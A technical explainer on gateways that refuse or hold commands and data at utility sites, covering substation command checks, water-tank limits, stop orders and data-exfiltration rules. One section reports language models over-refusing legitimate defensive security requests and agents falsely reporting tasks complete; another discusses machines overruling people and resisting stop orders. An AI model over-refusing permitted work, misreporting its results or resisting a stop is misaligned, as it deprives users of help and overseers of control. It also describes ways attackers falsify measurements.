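Information about maintenance is the hardest to keep current, because people have to enter it. *Supervisory Control*, an article on how control-room commands operate equipment, describes a function that lets operators block commands to breakers during maintenance. At the pumping station, a remote start could injure a technician with a hand in the pump, so the gateway should refuse it even from the most senior operator. Only someone at the station should be able to lift that block. The technician might leave without lifting it, and the pump would then fail to start when the tank is low, so the gateway should remind the control centre of any block that outlasts the planned work.

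The checks on the sender don't help against a thief with an operator's unlocked laptop, or against an operator who makes a mistake. The credentials are valid in both cases, so the gateway can only assess the effects the command would have.

### Predicting what a command would do

Between 2013 and 2016, the engineering company ABB developed a check on commands sent to electrical substations in a project called CODEF, working with the University of Illinois and two utilities, Bonneville Power Administration and Ameren Illinois. The U.S. Department of Energy's fact sheet on the project, *Collaborative Defense of Transmission and Distribution Protection and Control Devices*, says the check targets malicious commands that have the expected form and suit the equipment but would endanger the grid if carried out.

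A substation joins power lines through circuit breakers, which are large switches. Small computers called protective relays measure the lines and open the breakers when something goes wrong. Substations already have interlocks, which refuse some commands because of the position of other switches, but interlocks don't always examine an order to open a breaker. ABB's *Secured control of circuit breakers in a digital substation*, a patent granted in 2019, fills that gap as follows:

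1. A command to open or close a breaker arrives, and an added security layer holds it before it reaches the breaker.
2. The layer takes voltage and current measurements from its own device and from neighbouring ones, and calculates the load on each line.
3. From the present positions of the breakers, it works out how the lines would be connected after the command.
4. It predicts the load on each line in that new arrangement.
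5. It compares each prediction with the line's thermal limit, the load above which the line gets too hot.
6. If any line would exceed its limit, the layer blocks the command and alerts the operator. Otherwise it passes the command on.

In the full patent's example, two lines together supply a third, and opening the breaker on one leaves the other to carry the whole load. If, to use invented numbers, each supply line carries 60 megawatts and can carry 100, the remaining line would have to carry 120, so the layer blocks the command. It would do so whether the command came from an attacker or a tired operator, which ABB lists as an advantage. ABB also notes that deliberate switching is less urgent than protection against a fault, so the calculation doesn't always have to run in real time.

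The rule covers only what happens if the breaker obeys, but refusing has physical consequences too. An operator may want to open a breaker to save a burning transformer and accept an overloaded line for ten minutes, and the rule would block the command. *BALLAST* (2026), a proposal for defending industrial control systems, argues that a simulated copy of the plant should certify an automated countermeasure as safe before it takes effect. The same test makes sense for a refusal. The gateway would predict the state of the station with and without the command, and if both predicted states violate a limit, it should leave the choice to a person.

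### How CODEF performed, and what false measurements do to it

ABB demonstrated the distribution-level functions at an Ameren Illinois substation in March 2016 and the transmission-level functions at Bonneville in May. Nuqui (2016), in a presentation with the same title as the fact sheet, described the practical difficulties. The team could not easily build its prototypes into commercial relays, so it ran them on separate hardware connected to the relays. It switched on many space heaters to imitate a fault on a live test circuit.

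Three years later, *Cyber Security for Power Grids* (Nuqui, 2019) reported that the results suggested the functions were feasible and ready to perform in the field. ABB was assessing its own product, and neither presentation gives the number of attacks blocked or legitimate commands stopped. The demonstrations show that the check can run alongside real substation equipment, but a utility would have to measure for itself how often the check would refuse its operators' commands.

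The more basic difficulty is that every prediction relies on measurements, which an attacker can falsify. The Department of Energy listed a compromised relay's inability to tell falsified measurements from real ones among the barriers the project faced. If an attacker makes a heavily loaded line look lightly loaded, the security layer calculates correctly from false data and allows the dangerous command.

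CODEF's answer was to have the relays check one another. Nuqui (2014), in an earlier presentation on the project, gave an example in which an attacker feeds a false current to one relay. The relay infers a fault and opens its breaker, so the attacker gets what he wanted without sending a command at all. But the currents flowing into any junction must add up to zero, a rule known as Kirchhoff's current law. For the junctions in the example,

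I₁ + I₂ + I₅ = 0 and I₃ + I₄ + I₅ = 0

If the false value breaks one of these equations and the voltage shows no sign of a fault, the other relays vote to block the first relay.

This makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. An attacker can keep the first sum at zero by adding 500 amperes to I₁ and subtracting 500 from I₂, but this requires control of two measurements instead of one. The voltage would still look normal, so it is worth checking separately. Voting also creates a new danger, because a wrong vote can stop a relay from disconnecting a real fault, which is usually worse than a breaker opening for no reason.

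In *Cyber Attack Resilient Distance Protection and Circuit Breaker Control for Digital Substations*, Hong, Nuqui and colleagues (2019) connected commercial relays to a real-time simulator and tested the distance protection and breaker control functions against various intrusions. They used a separate algorithm to detect false measurements. They still called the functions research-grade.

Later work has mostly extended the prediction. ABB began a project in October 2016 to bring similar checks to high-voltage direct-current systems, aimed at insiders who send false commands or change settings. A later patent, *Securing against malicious control of circuit breakers in electrical substations*, also covers predicting voltages in neighbouring substations, because a command that looks harmless in one substation can cause trouble in the next. *An Artificially Intelligent Physical Model-Checking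 Approach to Detect Switching-Related Attacks*, from Florida International University, reported that software agents detected malicious and mistaken breaker commands on a standard 14-bus model of a power network, which is an easier test than a working substation with faulty sensors and unfinished repairs.

### The Idaho filter

Idaho National Laboratory and the company Visgence put the check in a separate device. Their Constrained Cyber Communication Device, or C3D, sits on the communication line to a protective relay and filters incoming commands. Idaho National Laboratory's *New technology shows promise in detecting, blocking grid cyberattacks* (2021) described a demonstration with an 11-metre mobile substation connected to the laboratory's full-scale test grid. Researchers made a series of remote access attempts, as an attacker would, and the device blocked them and alerted the operators.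 It also blocked a command for a sudden power spike that the researchers sent to the relays.

The announcement gives no counts or rates and no information on how the device handled ordinary commands. A filter that blocked every command would have passed the tests in the announcement. Idaho National Laboratory demonstrated C3D again at a workshop at the Western Area Power Administration in February 2022, but its page on the programme, *Protective Relay Permissive Communication*, gives no figures for that demonstration either.

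The programme's other idea needs less judgement from the device. Idaho National Laboratory's *Protective Relay Permissive Communication* (2023), a flyer with the same title, describes a limited state in which remote users cannot change a relay's settings, software or firmware, while operation and monitoring continue as usual. The device refuses all such changes, so it doesn't have to work out whether one is malicious.

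Blanket refusal suits commands that would disable the defence or its records. Changes to the gateway's software or logs are rare and can nearly always wait, so refusing them all causes the utility little trouble. The utility could keep the gateway in the limited state by default and lift that state only for planned updates, with two people's approval or with someone at the station. Pump commands are different, since operators need them every day and some are urgent.

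### Working through the tank

Suppose the pumping station's tank can hold 1,000 cubic metres and now holds 400, and the utility wants at least 200 in it. A command arrives to open the valve to a neighbouring district for three hours. Counting what the pumps put in, this would lower the tank by 100 cubic metres an hour. The sender's credentials are in order. The gateway predicts

400 − 3 × 100 = 100

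which is 100 below the minimum. It should refuse the command or shorten it to two hours, which leaves exactly 200. If the level sensor can be wrong by 20 cubic metres either way, the gateway should assume 380 and allow (380 − 200) / 100 = 1.8 hours, or 1 hour 48 minutes.

If an attacker has changed the reading to 800, the gateway predicts 500 and allows the command, but the tank actually ends up at 100. Any reading of 500 or more would get the full three hours past the simple check.

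An attacker can also cause a false block by falsifying readings, without sending any commands. If the tank holds 600 and the attacker makes it look like 400, the gateway refuses a good order, and the neighbouring district gets less water than it needs.

A water tank allows a check similar to Kirchhoff's law, because the change in its volume must equal inflow minus outflow. Say a technician confirmed 460 cubic metres at six in the morning. By noon the meters have recorded 240 in and 300 out, so the tank should hold 400. A reading of 800 is obviously wrong, but a reading of 500 is harder to catch because meter errors add up. If the outflow meter is off by 2%, its error reaches 100 cubic metres after 5,000 have flowed out, or about four days at this rate. After that, the gateway could no longer distinguish a reading that is false by 100 cubic metres from ordinary meter error, so someone would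 have to confirm the level again before then.

When the two estimates disagree, the gateway can use the lower one for commands that empty the tank and the higher one for commands that fill it. It should also alert the operators, because this rule still blocks safe commands if an attacker pushes the reading down. A float switch at the 200 mark, wired directly to the valve, is a useful backstop because it doesn't depend on the reading. It would close the valve after two hours even if the gateway had accepted the reading of 800.

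The gateway's prediction has to include every command it has already accepted. Otherwise, an attacker could split the command into three one-hour commands for consecutive hours and send them all at once. The gateway would compare each one with the current 400, predict 300 each time, and accept all three.

### Responses short of refusal

Shortening the command to two hours is partial execution. It works when part of the action is useful by itself, which is often the case for pumping water but never for opening a breaker. It is dangerous when the command is a sequence of steps. If the order is to close one supply valve and open another, carrying out only the first step leaves the town with no supply. The gateway also has to report what it did, or the operator will assume that the district received 300 cubic metres when it received 200.

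The gateway could also send the command back with a limit attached. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) uses this method for placing computing jobs in data centres. A simulation checks each plan, and if the plan fails, the planning software gets it back with a tighter constraint and tries again. Each retry requires an extra round trip. A human operator could get a message that three hours would leave 100 cubic metres and that the gateway can allow two hours at most, which is far more useful than "command rejected". The gateway should give such details only to senders it has verified, because an attacker could also use them to learn exactly how far he can go.

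Delay suits commands that will become safe later. If the pumps will have refilled the tank by evening, the gateway can hold the command until then. Some control standards support this. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model*, a manual for control software, describes an optional field that sets when the equipment carries out a command, although not all devices support it. But the gateway has to check the command again just before carrying it out, because a command that made sense at noon may be harmful at six, and the operator may have forgotten about it.

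A second confirmation is best for commands that are unusual but possibly right. It should go by another route, such as a phone call to a second operator, because an attacker with the first operator's laptop can click "yes" as easily as the operator can. The second operator needs to see the predicted result as well as the command. When the link is down, the gateway can't get this confirmation, but it can't receive most remote commands either, so it mainly needs a rule for commands given at the station.

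### Emergency access

An implanted heart defibrillator is the hardest case. It should refuse commands from strangers, because anyone who could reprogram it by radio could kill the patient. But in an emergency, the doctor who needs to change its settings may also be a stranger, at a hospital the patient has never visited. If the device requires a password the doctor doesn't have, the patient could die.

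One option is to require physical closeness for emergency access. A person who is touching the patient could already do harm in many other ways, so giving that person access adds little danger, while an attacker across the street gets no access. Likewise, someone inside the locked pumping station can already turn the valves by hand, so a key switch there that bypasses the gateway's refusals adds very little danger. Remote emergency access is riskier. It could require two named people and expire after an hour, and every use should raise an alarm.

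The utility also has to decide which limits can be overridden in an emergency. Part of the 200 cubic metres may be reserved for fighting fires. If the neighbouring district is on fire, the three-hour order that the gateway refused above may be the right one, even though it leaves only 100. The utility might set a second limit at 50, because below that level sediment from the bottom of the tank gets into the pipes. An authorised person should be able to go below 200 by declaring an emergency, but going below 50 should require someone at the station. If the gateway has only one limit, the utility has to either set it so high that the fire reserve can't be used in a fire or set it so low that the reserve can be drained at other times.

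### When obedience is best

There is some theory on how readily a machine should overrule the people it works for. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives orders from a human and may follow them or do something else. The human knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot has to work out what she wants from the orders she has given so far. They defined the robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* as

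Δ = E[value of the robot's choice − value of the order]

where E means the average. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience. Milli and colleagues proved that if the human always gives the best order, the best robot always obeys. If she makes mistakes, a robot that correctly infers what she wants can do better than one that follows every order, and in the long run the gain is larger the more mistakes she makes.

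However, this result assumes that the robot's model of the human is right. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed from the robot's model some of the features that mattered to the human. The robot then disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. Adding irrelevant features was much less harmful. The robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always followed orders. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

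A feature missing from the gateway's model could be the fire in the neighbouring district. The model contains the tank, the pumps and the minimum, so the operator's order looks like a mistake. Adding more limits and sensors doesn't help if the gateway has no information about the fire. This is a good reason to let a verified operator overrule most physical refusals after seeing the prediction, and to keep absolute refusals for a few cases such as the technician inside the pump.

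The paper also proposes a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. For the first ten orders, the robot obeys while checking whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would make that order the best choice. If they often wouldn't, its model probably can't represent what the human cares about, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better when features were missing and just as well when none were. The utility can do something similar by running the gateway's refusal rules in shadow mode and asking the operators about every command the gateway would have refused. It would need far more than ten commands, because most are routine and don't test the rules.

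The model assumes that human and robot have the same goal, so all this applies only to people who share the device's goal. It doesn't justify obeying an unverified sender. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

### An order to stop the device

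The gateway should obey an order to stop whenever the sender is verified and authorised to give it, without assessing whether stopping is a good idea. This applies even though the table of grounds seems to justify refusing, since stopping the gateway would disable the defence.

People mostly stop a device because they think it is malfunctioning. If the gateway could refuse a stop order on its merits, the faulty part would decide whether anyone could fix it. A gateway that wrongly concluded that the control centre was under attack would treat the order as part of the attack, and the operators would be unable to keep the tank from running dry. Milli and colleagues mention earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and others, in which a robot's obedience depends on how uncertain it is about what the human wants and how rational the human is. On that account, a confident robot with a wrong model may be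 the least likely to obey, so the stop function shouldn't depend on the device's reasoning.

An attacker could send the stop order first, so the order should be hard to forge, for instance by requiring a hardware key and a second person. If an attacker gets past those checks, the gateway stops and the station loses some protection. That loss is limited if stopping ends only the gateway's own decisions, leaves the ordinary firewall rules in place and sends an alarm to several people, whereas there is no such limit on the damage a gateway can do if nobody can stop it.

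The order to stop should also apply only to the gateway's actions and not give permission to erase its records. If a message orders the gateway to stop and delete its logs, the gateway should stop, keep the logs and treat the deletion as a separate command that needs its own approval. The station also needs a physical switch in case the gateway's identity check is broken. "Keeping a person able to intervene" covers how to keep such controls working.

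### Refusals that nobody planned

A device can also refuse for reasons that nobody at the site chose if its gateway uses a language model to analyse malware or plan a response, because developers train these models to turn down requests that look like hacking. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse to help people doing legitimate defensive work. They collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, and used text patterns to detect refusals. They also counted vague answers that avoided the actionable details as refusals.

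The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, ranging from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. The differences between kinds of prompt were larger:

| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without it | 11.2% |
| Claiming authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without such a claim | 11.6% |
| About system hardening | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
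| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

Surprisingly, prompts that claimed authorisation were refused more often. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them. But students probably mentioned their authorisation more often when the request already sounded suspicious, which would explain some of the difference. The researchers got better evidence by removing the claims from the prompts, after which the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, they describe rewording the refused prompts, and some of those might have succeeded on a second try without any change.

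The most striking figure in the paper is a 50.0% refusal rate for prompts that had both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation. The published percentages imply only about ten such prompts, so two or three different answers would have changed the rate a lot. The difference in refusal rate for attack vocabulary alone is based on roughly 120 prompts, so it is more reliable. Newer models may behave differently, and a utility would have to test the model its gateway uses.

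A model should not accept a written claim of authorisation as proof, because anyone can type one. The gateway should establish the sender's rights from credentials before passing the request to the model, just as it does for a command to the pumps. The model may still refuse. Campbell and colleagues warn that while a student can rephrase a refused question, an autonomous agent may fail silently and report the task as complete. The gateway therefore has to check that the model returned a usable response. If it didn't, the gateway should apply a fixed rule, such as blocking the suspicious address for an hour, and tell the operators that the model refused.

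## When a device should block a data transfer

Mistakenly blocking outgoing data usually does less harm than mistakenly refusing a command, because the site still has the data and can send it again. If the gateway mistakenly lets data out to an attacker, nobody can get it back. For most transfers, this is a reason to block first and investigate afterwards. The main exceptions are safety alarms and live readings, which lose their value within minutes. The gateway has to identify these with only a partial view of the traffic.

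### What the gateway can see

A gateway can record the destination address, time, data volume and burst pattern of each outgoing connection. It can often record the destination's name too, because equipment normally looks up a name before it connects.

Encryption hides the content of a transfer but leaves most other information about it visible. *Spying on the Smart Home* (2017) showed that someone watching only the traffic rates of encrypted household devices, such as a Nest security camera, could match those rates to events like movement in the home. *I Still See You* (2024) still described traffic bursts as a clear sign of which devices a home contains and what people there are doing. A gateway can therefore recognise that a camera is streaming without seeing the picture, but it can't distinguish 2 GB of encrypted pump logs from 2 GB of encrypted stolen customer records sent to the same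 server.

Some equipment also encrypts its name lookups, which leaves the gateway with only a numeric address. Large hosting companies serve many customers from one address, so blocking it may cut off an unrelated service. The utility can avoid this by making all equipment at the pumping station use the gateway for lookups. The gateway should also limit lookups, because an attacker can smuggle out a file by hiding small pieces of it in the names that an infected machine looks up.

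Four kinds of rule are available, and each has its own gaps:

| Rule | What it stops | What it misses | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted destinations | Transfers to an attacker's own server | Theft through a permitted server | New services, and backup servers that nobody listed |
| Volume limit | Large, fast transfers | Small secrets and slow theft | Rare large uploads, backlogs after an outage |
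| Content check | Readable files or records of a known kind | Anything the attacker encrypts or disguises | Confidentiality, and equipment that rejects inspection |
| One-way link | All traffic in the closed direction | All traffic in the open direction | Replies, and either monitoring or remote commands |

### Permitted destinations

A list of permitted destinations works best for equipment with a single job. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, defined a standard way for manufacturers to supply one. The standard is also known as RFC 8520 or MUD. Its simplest example is a light bulb, which may need to reach the service that controls it but has no reason to contact a printer or a news site. The procedure is as follows:

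1. When the bulb joins the network, it sends out a web address that identifies its type.
2. The router or switch passes the address to a program called the MUD manager.
3. The manager downloads a file from that address, along with a signature, and checks that the signature is valid.
4. The manager turns the file into access rules for the local network.
5. The router or switch allows the listed connections and refuses the rest.

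The file can name particular servers or a class such as "controller", and the local administrator enters the addresses for that class. A manufacturer of pump controllers could therefore allow contact with a utility's control centre without knowing its address.

Lear and colleagues describe the contents of the file as "not directives, but suggestions", and leave the final decision to the local administrator. A utility may well want stricter rules than the manufacturer's, because the intended connections listed in the file could include some that collect usage data for the manufacturer's own benefit.

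A device can also misreport its type to get access meant for another model. This is harder if the web address is part of a certificate, and the standard advises against giving extra access to devices that identify themselves less securely. If a manufacturer goes out of business and someone else buys its domain name, the new owner may be able to supply files for equipment still in use, so the manager should ask an administrator before accepting a changed file. If the manager can't reach the manufacturer's server, it can keep using its saved copy for a while, which suits a station with an unreliable link.

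The standard is not meant for general-purpose computers, whose manufacturers can't predict what people will do with them. *Verifying and Monitoring IoTs Network Behavior using MUD Profiles* (2019) found that a small set of fixed rules could cover 22 of 28 household devices, including a blood pressure monitor. The Amazon Echo speaker was one of the hard devices to cover, because its owner can add functions that need new connections. A pump controller is much more like the blood pressure monitor than the Echo.

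Many devices come without such a file. *IDIoT* (2017) suggested allowing all traffic for a trial period, recording it, and turning the record into a list of what to allow. This is practical, but the list will miss rare traffic such as software updates, and it will include an attacker's server if the device was already infected.

Ordinary observation can miss much of a device's traffic. *The Forest Behind the Tree* (2025) blocked the traffic of ten smart home devices to see what they would try next, and found 254 distinct traffic flows, over 27% of which appeared only with this method. The pumping station's backup connection likewise appears only when the main link is down, so the utility should disconnect that link on purpose before it treats a recorded list as complete. A list recorded at one site may also not fit another. He, Bryson and colleagues pointed out in *Can Allowlists Capture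 the Variability of Home IoT Device Network Behavior?* that earlier studies had typically measured devices in controlled laboratories, and a list that fits a laboratory may not fit a real home.

### Which destinations a device needs

A record of a device's connections doesn't show which ones it needs. *Blocking without Breaking* (Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues, 2021) tested for this by blocking destinations one at a time and checking whether each device still worked.

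The researchers tested 31 household devices, mainly on one function each, such as switching on a bulb or playing a video. A script turned the device on, waited for it to start, triggered the function through a phone app or a synthetic voice, and checked the result from a screenshot or a burst of traffic. Because household devices sometimes fail for no obvious reason, the script repeated this at least ten times, until 80% of the results agreed. The researchers listed every destination the device contacted, blocked the first one, and ran the test again. If the function still worked, they marked the destination as non-essential and left it blocked while they tested the next. If the function failed, they unblocked the destination and marked it as required.

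Sixteen of the 31 devices contacted at least one destination they didn't need, and 62 of the 119 destinations were non-essential. People compile general blocklists mostly for websites and smart TVs, and the best of the four that the researchers checked contained only six of the 62. According to the paper, 91% of the non-essential destinations were on none of the four lists.

Mandalari and colleagues then blocked all the non-essential destinations for a week and ran each device's main function once a day. All 217 attempts succeeded. This is good evidence that blocking can leave the main function intact, but weak evidence about functions that a device rarely uses. A Samsung smart home hub had only one non-essential destination, which, judging by its name, was a server for firmware updates. With that server blocked, the bulbs and plugs connected to the hub would keep working, but security flaws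 in the hub would go unrepaired.

The order of the tests can also affect the result. Suppose a pump controller can send its readings to either of two servers. The test blocks the first server, the controller switches to the second, and the first is recorded as non-essential. The test then blocks the second as well, the controller fails, and the second is recorded as required. A utility that blocked transfers based on these results would lose its backup.

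The list also has to be specific to the device. One Amazon server was unnecessary for an Allure speaker but essential for Amazon's Echo Dot. Blocking by company name would be even less precise, since 12 of the 31 devices used the same company's domain for both essential and non-essential traffic.

For homes, Mandalari and colleagues preferred to block only known non-essential destinations, so that a device keeps working if it needs to contact a new server. Where security matters more than function, they suggested allowing only required destinations. The pumping station needs both security and function, but its equipment rarely changes and the utility can plan the changes, so allowing only required destinations is reasonable there.

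Those measurements date from 2020. Palmese, Mandalari and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Detection of Non-Essential IoT Traffic on the Home Gateway*, repeated the exercise with eight devices and recorded their traffic for four months:

| Device | Required destinations | Non-essential destinations | Share of traffic that was non-essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roku TV stick | 1 | 120 | 81.1% |
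| Amazon Echo Dot 3 | 2 | 48 | 92.6% |
| Amazon Echo Dot 4 | 2 | 46 | 94.2% |
| Yi camera | 1 | 36 | 91.6% |
| TP-Link Kasa bulb | 1 | 3 | 2.6% |
| TP-Link Tapo plug | 2 | 2 | 0.9% |
| Yeelight bulb | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| SwitchBot hub | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The earlier study found only eight non-essential destinations for a Roku TV. The later count is fifteen times as high, but the two aren't comparable because the earlier list came from short test runs and combined servers with similar names. The traffic shares aren't comparable either. In 2021 the researchers found very little non-essential data, but they measured it while the devices were performing a function, whereas the later recording includes long idle periods.

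Palmese and colleagues also trained a program to recognise non-essential traffic from packet sizes, timing and similar features, without using names or addresses. This could help with destinations nobody has listed yet. They trained it on the first 30 days of traffic, and over the following three months its F1 score, which falls with both missed and wrongly flagged traffic, stayed above 90% for every device. But these were the same eight devices it was trained on, so the score is weak evidence that the program would work on a new device, such as a pump controller.

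### Limiting the volume

A list of permitted destinations doesn't help if the attacker uses a server on the list, so the gateway also needs a limit on how much data may leave.

The pumping station normally sends 5 MB a day, and the utility sets the daily limit at 20 MB. One night an attacker's program on the station's logging computer starts to upload 2 GB. The gateway lets the first 20 MB through and holds the other 1,980 MB, so the attacker gets 1% of the data, or slightly less if the station has already sent its usual 5 MB that day. Even that can do serious damage, because a password list and the settings of both pumps might fit into 0.1 MB, which is too little for any practical volume limit to stop.

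A patient attacker can take all 2 GB in 100 days at the limit of 20 MB a day. If the station's own 5 MB a day counts towards the limit, the attacker has 15 MB a day and needs 134 days. An intruder might go unnoticed for much longer than that at an unstaffed site.

A second limit over a longer period slows this down. The station sends about 150 MB in 30 days. A limit of 200 MB per 30 days leaves the attacker only 50 MB, so stealing 2 GB would take 40 periods, or more than three years. But one legitimate 60 MB upload would also exceed the limit, so somebody would have to approve it. The daily limit is still necessary, because without it the attacker could take the whole 50 MB in one night.

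Outages cause false blocks too. If the link is down for four days, the station has 20 MB of stored readings to send when the link returns, plus 5 MB for the current day. That 25 MB exceeds the limit, so the gateway would hold the last 5 MB. If it sends the oldest readings first, it holds the current ones, which the operators need most. The gateway should send current readings first and raise the limit by 5 MB for each day the link was down.

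Holding a transfer is also technically difficult because an encrypted connection soon times out if the gateway pauses it. In practice, the gateway has to cut the connection and let the sender try again after someone approves the transfer. The utility could instead require staff and contractors to place large files in an outbox on the gateway. The gateway can then check the full size before anything leaves and hold all 2 GB instead of only the last 1,980 MB. An attacker's program would probably try to connect directly, but the utility can set a lower limit for direct connections once legitimate large files no longer use them.

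### Content checks and one-way links

If the gateway can read the data, it can check what is leaving. At the pumping station, the utility can make this possible by having the gateway encrypt the readings just before they go out. A tank level should be a number between zero and 1,000 cubic metres, so the gateway can refuse a message that contains anything else. An attacker could still hide data in the last decimal places of a reading, but the gateway can make this harder by rounding each value to the sensor's precision.

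To inspect traffic that equipment encrypts itself, the gateway would have to decrypt each message and then encrypt it again. This works only if the equipment accepts the gateway's certificate, and household devices generally give the owner no way to install one. Decryption also gives anyone who takes over the gateway access to everything that passes through it. For the maintenance contractor's encrypted sessions, it is probably better to restrict the destination and volume than to inspect the content.

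A one-way link uses hardware to restrict data to one direction. One common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other, so no change to the software can send data backwards. If the link carries data only out of the station, the control centre can monitor the pumps and nobody outside can send them a command. This doesn't prevent data theft, because stolen data can leave over the same link. A link that carries data only inwards prevents theft, but the operators no longer receive readings.

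Either version of the one-way link also prevents the receiver from confirming that a message arrived, so the sender has to repeat important messages. The pumping station needs traffic in both directions, so it can't use a one-way link as its main connection. It could use an outward link to send copies of the gateway's logs to a log server, so that an intruder there has no route back into the station.

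Blocking all outgoing traffic is the crudest option. *Spying on the Smart Home* tested this on seven household devices. Four kept limited functions, and three stopped working entirely.

### What commercial home products detected

In *Protected or Porous* (2023), Mandalari, Haddadi and colleagues tested eight popular products marketed as protecting household devices. They connected 79 devices and ran more than 4,000 simulated attacks and privacy leaks, repeating each kind 30 times. A product passed a test if it reported the threat even once.

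In the test closest to the 2 GB upload, devices of all kinds, including ones without a camera, appeared to send video at the same time. Five products claimed to detect anomalies like this, but none did. Three claimed to detect personal details leaving the home in readable form, and none of them did either. Four of the eight products recognised known malicious destinations, a much easier task because it only requires an up-to-date list.

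The paper reports that the eight products detected an average of 3 attacks in 14 security tests. Its detailed results add up to 16 detections, an average of 2 per product. The average is about 3 only if one leaves out the three products that detected nothing. Snort, a free intrusion detection program, recognised all of the attacks, so they were not especially subtle.

False alarms were rare. In a month with 12 devices connected, one product raised a single false alarm and blocked a harmless connection. This is only weak evidence in the products' favour, because a product that rarely reacts has few chances to make that mistake. Mandalari and colleagues suggested that some manufacturers may have chosen cautious settings to avoid false alarms and outages.

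The security products also send out data. Seven of the eight analysed traffic in the cloud, so a household that buys one to keep its data at home gives another company a record of its devices' activity. One manufacturer's policy allowed it to keep personal data for ten years. Another promised to pass on only anonymised data, but its product contacted an analytics company directly, which revealed the household's internet address. The one product that analysed traffic locally still sent some metadata to the cloud when needed, and its maker stored some user information indefinitely.

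The tests used default settings, and McAfee responded that the researchers had tested an old version of its product. The results are three years old and can't show how good today's products are. But the utility can easily repeat the upload test before relying on its gateway, by sending a harmless 2 GB file from the station and checking how the gateway responds.

### Quarantining a household

An internet provider can stop infected devices from sending traffic by restricting the customer's whole connection. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied a European provider that did this to customers whose devices were infected with Mirai. This malware takes over cameras, routers and similar devices and uses them to flood other networks with traffic.

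The provider moved these customers into a "walled garden", where they could reach only 41 internet domains, including antivirus tools, webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. Any other web page led to a notice about the infection. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about the steps they had taken, but lost this option after two more quarantines within 30 days. They could also ask the staff for help or wait 30 days for automatic release.

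In the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups:

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Infections disappeared in 92% of quarantined households, about 18 percentage points more than in the control group, or seven more households in a group of 40. Most infections would have disappeared without quarantine, partly because Mirai usually doesn't survive a restart. The difference in infection times was statistically significant, but its true size is uncertain because the groups were small. Email had no measurable effect.

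Quarantine also disrupted people's lives. In an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, 18 told the provider they couldn't work, 13 complained about the disruption and five threatened to cancel their contracts. The researchers later interviewed 76 customers from all the groups that had received a notice. Seventeen said they were satisfied with how the provider handled the problem, and nine were dissatisfied or angry. The angriest included people who ran small businesses on a household connection. Some customers wanted a warning before the provider cut them off, the name of the infected device, and staff they could reach in the evening or at the weekend.

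Householders seem to tolerate a fairly harsh block if they understand the reason and can get it lifted quickly. However, fewer than half of the customers the researchers called agreed to an interview, and people who have already been through a quarantine may judge it differently from people asked to agree to one in advance. The section "Who answers for what the device does" covers whether a provider may legally impose a quarantine.

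The provider had to restrict the whole household because it couldn't identify the infected device from outside. A gateway inside the home can block only the camera and leave the laptop connected. At the pumping station, the gateway can stop the logging computer from sending files while the pump controllers keep sending readings.

### When to block, hold or let through

The most cautious approach is to ask a person about every unfamiliar connection. Indiana University's Luddy School describes Block-Pi, a small home computer that allows unusual connections only with the user's explicit permission. The Roku stick's 121 destinations could trigger more than a hundred questions, and few people would read them all. Holding a transfer for approval makes sense when such transfers are rare and the person asked can find out what the data is for.

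For the pumping station, the rules might look like this:

| Outgoing data | Response | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety alarms | Always let through | To the control centre, in a fixed format |
| Current readings | Let through | To the control centre, within the expected range |
| Clock checks and update requests | Let through | To listed servers only |
| Stored readings after an outage | Let through | Up to 5 MB for each day offline |
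| A large file to a permitted destination | Hold | Until a named person approves it |
| Any file to a new destination | Hold | Until someone confirms the request by phone |
| Password files and pump programs | Block | Except in planned backups |
| Files from a computer that is probably infected | Block | Until someone has cleaned it |

The cost rule from "Choosing which actions the device may take without asking" supports holding large files on weak evidence, since delaying a log file by a day does very little harm. It also supports letting alarms through on almost any evidence, because a blocked alarm could leave the town without water.

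Alarms need a separate allowance. If they shared the 20 MB limit, an attacker could use it up with a pointless upload and silence every alarm for the rest of the day. But a thief could also try to send stolen data through a channel that is always open. The gateway can reduce this risk by accepting only a short code from the equipment and writing the alarm message itself. With 64 possible codes, each code can carry at most 6 bits of stolen data, so 2 GB would take about 2.7 billion alarms. A 16-character password, at 8 bits a character, would take only 22, so the gateway should also alert the operators to an unusual run of alarms, while still delivering every one.

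An alarm from an infected controller may be false. The gateway should still deliver it, with a note that the source is suspect, because a tank may be running dry even if the controller reporting it is infected.

The person who approves a held transfer needs to see which machine is sending it, where it is going, how big it is and who asked for it. If a request for three months of pump logs appears to come from a contractor, the operator should call the number in the contract, not the one in the request. An email alone is a poor way to announce a hold, and a notice on the control room screen is harder to miss. Çetin and colleagues interviewed 16 customers who had been notified only by email, and only six remembered reading the message. Some customers mistook the provider's warning for fraud.

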